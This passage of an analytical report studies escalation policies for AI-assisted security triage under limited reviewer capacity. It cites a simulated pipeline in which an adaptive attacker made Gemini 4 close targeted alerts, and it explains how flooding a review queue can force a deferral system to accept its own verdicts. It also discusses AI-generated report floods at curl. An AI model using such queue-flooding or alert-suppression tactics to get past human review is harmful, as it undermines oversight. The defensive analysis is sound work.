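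Most of the protection seems to come from how the pipeline creates alerts. It passes part of each signal's weight to linked people, devices and services, so a single attack often raises several alerts. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed an attack, but each of those attacks had at least one other alert that it did not close. The policy matters more with a careless model. The Qwen version that lost 15 attacks would have lost about 22 without the policy and the stricter rule.

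Zero losses out of 25 is also weak evidence. A model that lost 11% of such attacks would have about a one in twenty chance of losing none of 25. On three new simulations, generated after Canale had fixed the design, Gemini 4 lost four attacks. The pipeline kept 57% of all attacks, again with 5.8 false alerts a day. Canale does not report how many of these attacks depended on the model, but if it was about 25 again, Gemini 4 lost roughly one in six.

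The adaptive attacker also failed against the complete pipeline, but it had only seven attacks to try. It got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert in two of them, but each of those attacks had another alert that the attacker could not alter. Even a method that worked a third of the time would fail on all seven attacks 6% of the time.

Far more attacks never reach the model. The pipeline found 88% of attacks from the 16 types that existed when Canale tuned the detection rules, but only 17% of attacks from the ten types written later. The attacks it missed never reach a reviewer, like those that web detectors confidently miss. They raise no alert, so no rule for escalating alerts can help.

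The pipeline probably performs better here than it would in a real organisation, because the simulation has complete logs and can reliably link people to their devices, which makes it easier to raise several alerts about one attack. Canale is the study's only author and wrote the attacks, the harmless activity, the detection rules and the design essay that the study tests. Canale also published the code and results, which makes the work easier to check, and many findings are unfavourable to the design.

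Canale also ran the detection methods on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included staged attacks. With only one kind of log and no table linking people to devices, the methods produced just one alert that caught attack activity within the limit of ten false alerts a day.

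## What happens to escalated cases when reviewers are few

Canale's detection rates, like all figures for sensitivity with escalation, hold only if a person examines each escalated case in time and judges it correctly. Reviewers can make mistakes, and they will fall behind if a system keeps escalating cases faster than they can read them.

### Ten thousand cases and 600 reviews

Suppose a system triages 10,000 cases a day, of which 100 are real, and its analysts can review 600. Its ternary policy confirms 60 of the real cases, rejects 10 and escalates 30. On an ordinary day it also escalates 470 harmless cases, so its escalation rate is 5%. The analysts read all 500 and, if they make no mistakes, raise the number of detections from 60 to 90.

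Then somebody pushes another 500 harmless cases into the queue, which raises the escalation rate to 10%. The analysts can read at most 600 of that day's 1,000 escalations, so the backlog grows by 400 a day. If they pick cases at random, they reach 18 of the 30 real ones, and detections fall to 78. Sensitivity with escalation is still 90%, because it counts the 12 real cases that nobody read as detected.

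The order in which analysts review cases makes a large difference. If they take the oldest first, they spend 400 of the second day's reviews on leftovers and reach only 200 new cases. From the third day, they read no case on the day it arrives. If a review is useless after a day, as it may be for an attack in progress, the ternary policy from then on detects only the 60 cases it confirms itself. Taking the newest cases first avoids this, but leaves 400 cases a day unread for as long as the flood lasts.

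Vulnerability reports may still be useful after a week, so delay matters less for them. But after ten days of flooding, the backlog is 4,000 cases and a new case waits almost a week. When the flood stops, the analysts can reduce the backlog by only 100 cases a day, so they need 40 days to clear it.

Suppose that a binary policy confirms half of the real cases and 10% of the harmless cases that the ternary policy would escalate. Suppose also that reviewers make no mistakes. The table uses the earlier costs of 100 for a miss, 10 for a false confirmation and 1 for a review. A real case that nobody reviews within a day counts as a miss.

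| Day and policy | Real cases detected in time | Reviews | False confirmations of hard cases | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, ternary | 90 | 500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Ordinary day, binary | 75 | 0 | 47 | 2,970 |
| First flooded day, ternary | 78 | 600 | 0 | 2,800 |
| Third flooded day onwards, ternary, oldest first | 60 | 600 | 0 | 4,600 |
| Any flooded day, binary | 75 | 0 | 97 | 3,470 |
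| Any flooded day, 600 random reviews, system decides the rest | 84 | 600 | 39 | 2,590 |

From the third flooded day, the binary policy detects more and costs less than a ternary policy whose analysts read the oldest cases first. The compromise in the last row does better than both by escalating only as many cases as the analysts can read and having the system decide the other 400.

More generally, let *f* be the share of escalated real cases that analysts reach in time, *r* the share of those that they recognise, and *g* the share that a binary policy would have confirmed. The ternary policy detects more real cases only if

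*f·r* > *g*.

On the first flooded day, *f* is 0.6 and *g* is 0.5, so the analysts must recognise more than 83% of the real cases they read. This figure doesn't account for false confirmations, which make the binary policy worse.

An operator using this comparison should also measure *g* on attacked cases. If attackers disguise the 30 hard cases so well that the binary policy confirms only three, *g* is 0.1. Analysts who review 60% of the cases then need to recognise only one in six of those to match it. The argument for a binary policy is therefore strongest when its forced decisions stay accurate under attack and reviews come late or add little. It is weak when a reviewer can get evidence that the system lacks.

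### A review cost that rises with the backlog

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each review, which is wrong for a busy queue because each new case also delays the ones behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) makes the penalty depend on how many cases are already waiting.

In their model, a language model answers a question and gives a confidence level. The system can accept the answer or defer it to a queue of experts. A wrong answer that the system accepts has a cost *c*, each review has a fixed cost, and each case in the queue adds a small cost for every round it waits. The best policy defers an answer when

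*c*·(1 − *h*) > *m*(*b*),

where *h* is the probability that an answer at this confidence level is right and *m*(*b*) is the full cost of adding one more case when *b* are already waiting. This full cost is the price of the review plus the expected rise in all future costs. It increases with the backlog, so the system defers fewer and fewer kinds of answer as the queue grows, and none when it is full. At that point it is following a binary policy.

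In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. A question arrives every round, but the experts finish a case in only 35% of rounds. If reviews were immediate, the system should defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. With these experts, the limit under the paper's formula is about 69% or lower, even when the queue is empty.

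The system also has to learn how accurate each confidence level is, and it can do so only from deferred answers that an expert has checked. If a few early reviews make a confidence level look better than it is, the system may start accepting those answers and never get the reviews that would correct the estimate. The proposed algorithm therefore assumes the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the reviews so far, which makes it defer more when it has little data. Saketos and colleagues prove that the extra loss from learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds at worst, and much more slowly when the accuracies are clearly above or below the thresholds. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

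They tested this with small language models from the Qwen family on mathematical and medical questions. They measured confidence as the share of 20 generated answers that agreed. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor predictor of accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A policy that treated the agreement share as the probability of being correct had 20 to 65 times the extra cost of the best learning algorithm. On the mathematical questions, the same policy worked about as well as the standard version of their algorithm. Policies that ignored the queue generally did far worse when experts were slow.

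The rule is a sensible basis for triage, but the model assumes that experts are always right and that there is no attacker. An attacker could exploit the rule by flooding the review queue, then sending a real attack that the system would normally escalate. With the queue full, the system would accept its own verdict instead. The learning method is also vulnerable, because if an attack produces confident misses at a level where the system already accepts verdicts without review, no reviews will reveal the problem.

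### How accurate the reviewers must be

An escalation rate doesn't show how many escalated cases end with the right verdict. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, make this explicit by calculating the reliability of the AI system and its reviewers together:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × accuracy of review.

One study tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence, and answers below a threshold went to a clinician. Systems with similar accuracy can create quite different workloads for reviewers. On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the answers right and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To meet a target of 76% with the required statistical confidence, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6%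 of Sonnet 5's.

No clinician reviewed the escalated cases for the study. Chatrath and colleagues assume that reviewers get 90% of them right, so no policy in their test can be more than 90% reliable. They state this assumption openly and report, with each result, the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the policy would still meet its target. By their formula, every ten-point drop in reviewer accuracy lowers reliability by 3.9 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 points for Sonnet 5, if review rates stay the same.

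The same formula covers lateness if late reviews count as wrong. Reviewers who reach 60% of cases in time and get 90% of those right have an effective accuracy of 54%. That would lower GPT-5.4's reliability by about 14 points without changing its escalation rate. Chatrath and colleagues also warn that reviewer accuracy may depend on the policy, because a system that escalates selectively may send reviewers its hardest cases.

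None of the attack experiments in the earlier sections gave escalated cases to human analysts, so they also can't show how often analysts are right under attack or whether the label "inconclusive" changes their judgement. The label could make an analyst more careful or suggest that the case is probably harmless. The study of labels that Fujiyama and Shamim could not run would have addressed part of this.

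Indirect evidence gives some reason to doubt a figure like 90%. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which readers preferred clear, well-organised AI explanations even when these were wrong. The readers were not analysts judging escalated cases, but an attacker who writes part of a case can also write clearly. Experts also change their minds when no attacker is involved. Daniel Stenberg, founder of the data-transfer software curl, describes in his *Daniel's week* letter of 18 April 2026 confirming a report as a vulnerability and then deciding that it was "just a bug".

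### Queues of vulnerability reports

curl's own review queue shows what overload looks like in practice. The software runs in phones, cars and a great many online services, and from April 2019 the project paid outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. By 2026 it was receiving many AI-written reports that looked plausible and had no substance. LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program* quotes him as saying that these "take a serious mental toll to manage" and sometimes a long time to disprove.

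Reports that are partly right take time too. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 16 January 2026 describes seven reports that arrived within sixteen hours. Some identified real bugs, but the team needed what he calls "a good while" to conclude that none was a vulnerability.

The curl project stopped paying at the end of January and moved its reports to another platform. A month later, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the flow of reports had fallen substantially, though he was unsure whether the end of payments or the move was the cause. In March, curl returned to its old platform, HackerOne, still without payments.

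The number of reports then rose again, but their quality was much better. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that worthless reports were no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities. Ding and colleagues put the valid share at around 5% in mid-2025. If both figures are right, the team had roughly six times as many vulnerabilities to fix, and even a perfect filter for bad reports would not have removed that work.

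Averages also understate the problem. Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) gives a rate of just over one report a day in May. But according to his *Daniel's week* of 18 May 2026, the project received 18 within 24 hours that month, as many as it used to get in two months.

curl then refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg describes great relief among the maintainers and no emergencies, but says it is too early to know whether attackers benefited. The team expected a rush when it reopened. Instead, his *Daniel's week* of 8 August 2026 counts seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability of low severity. It is unclear what happened to the reports that people would otherwise have sent in July.

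The workload has continued. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that a release on 14 October would fix 22 flaws, and that the team had brought it forward because of one rather significant flaw. A report of such a flaw sent at the beginning of July would have gone unread for a month.

HackerOne's pause of a different programme, the Internet Bug Bounty, is weaker evidence about triage. Agarwal (2026) says in *Refute-or-Promote* that AI-amplified submissions had overwhelmed the programme's triage capacity. But when HackerOne (2026) stopped accepting new submissions on 27 March, it said that flaws were being discovered faster than open-source projects could fix them. The programme paid only for flaws that a project had already confirmed, fixed and disclosed, so the hardest triage decisions came before a submission reached it.

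HackerOne continued to process the submissions it already had, but paid less for them. Lyons (2026), in *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*, reported in May that a researcher who had waited months received a much reduced payment. The rate for a medium-severity flaw had fallen from $1,843 to $297. HackerOne's policy page still showed the pause in early June.

In these cases, submissions alone caused the overload, without any attack on a classifier. Many of the people who sent the reports were honest and often right. The organisations' responses still matter for a ternary policy under attack, because a deliberate flood could also lead an organisation to close its queue, and then nobody would look at new cases, including real ones.

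### Ways to shorten the queue

The easiest remedy is to rank the queue. In the example with 600 reviews, a ranking that put 27 of the 30 real cases among the first 600 would bring detections on a flooded day to 87, almost as many as on an ordinary day. But an attacker who knows the ranking can send 600 harmless cases that rank above the real ones. The ranking should therefore rely on information the attacker can't write, such as the importance of the affected machine. Reviewing a random sample also helps.

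Limits on each sender work if attackers can't easily create many accounts. If five accounts sent the 500 extra cases in the example, a limit of ten escalations per account would reduce them to 50, and the analysts could read everything. If 500 accounts sent one case each, the limit would have no effect. Stenberg therefore also wants reporting systems to allow minimum account ages and to use reporters' reputations.

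The Node.js project, which maintains a widely used system for running JavaScript, received more low-quality vulnerability reports than its security team could handle. It now requires reporters to have a minimum score based on their earlier reports (Node.js, 2026, *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*). This keeps out throwaway accounts, but newcomers with a real finding must contact the team another way. The requirement is also hard to apply to web requests, which often come from people with no account or history.

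Another approach is to ask for evidence before a person reviews a case. Ding and colleagues argue that triage systems should test whether a report's claim is true, not whether AI wrote the report, since AI-written reports can be correct. A project might require reporters to supply a test that it can run in its own environment. This moves work from the reviewer to the reporter and follows the same principle as the anchored checks. But reports of real flaws can fail such a test, as with OpenAnt, so a failed test is a better reason to lower a case's priority than to reject it.

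Automatic second checks can remove much more of the queue. Agarwal had AI agents try to disprove about 171 suspected flaws in security libraries and other software, and they rejected about 79% before anyone reported them. But agreement among the agents did not reliably show that they were right. Ten reviewing agents unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, and a single practical test refuted it. In another case, the agents unanimously rejected a finding that later received an entry in the public vulnerability catalogue. These are Agarwal's own figures, assembled largely after the fact, and nobody knows how many of the other rejected findings were real.

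A second check can help an overloaded team even if it is not very accurate. On the first flooded day, analysts who pick at random miss 40% of the escalated real cases, so any check that shortens the queue to 600 cases or fewer and wrongly rejects less than 40% of the real ones is an improvement. If it rejected 79% of the harmless cases and 10% of the real ones, about 230 would remain. The analysts could read them all, and detections would rise from 78 to 87. On an ordinary day, the same check would lower detections from 90 to 87, because the analysts could have read every case without it. It makes sense, then, to let the check reject cases only when the queue is too long, and otherwise just rank them.
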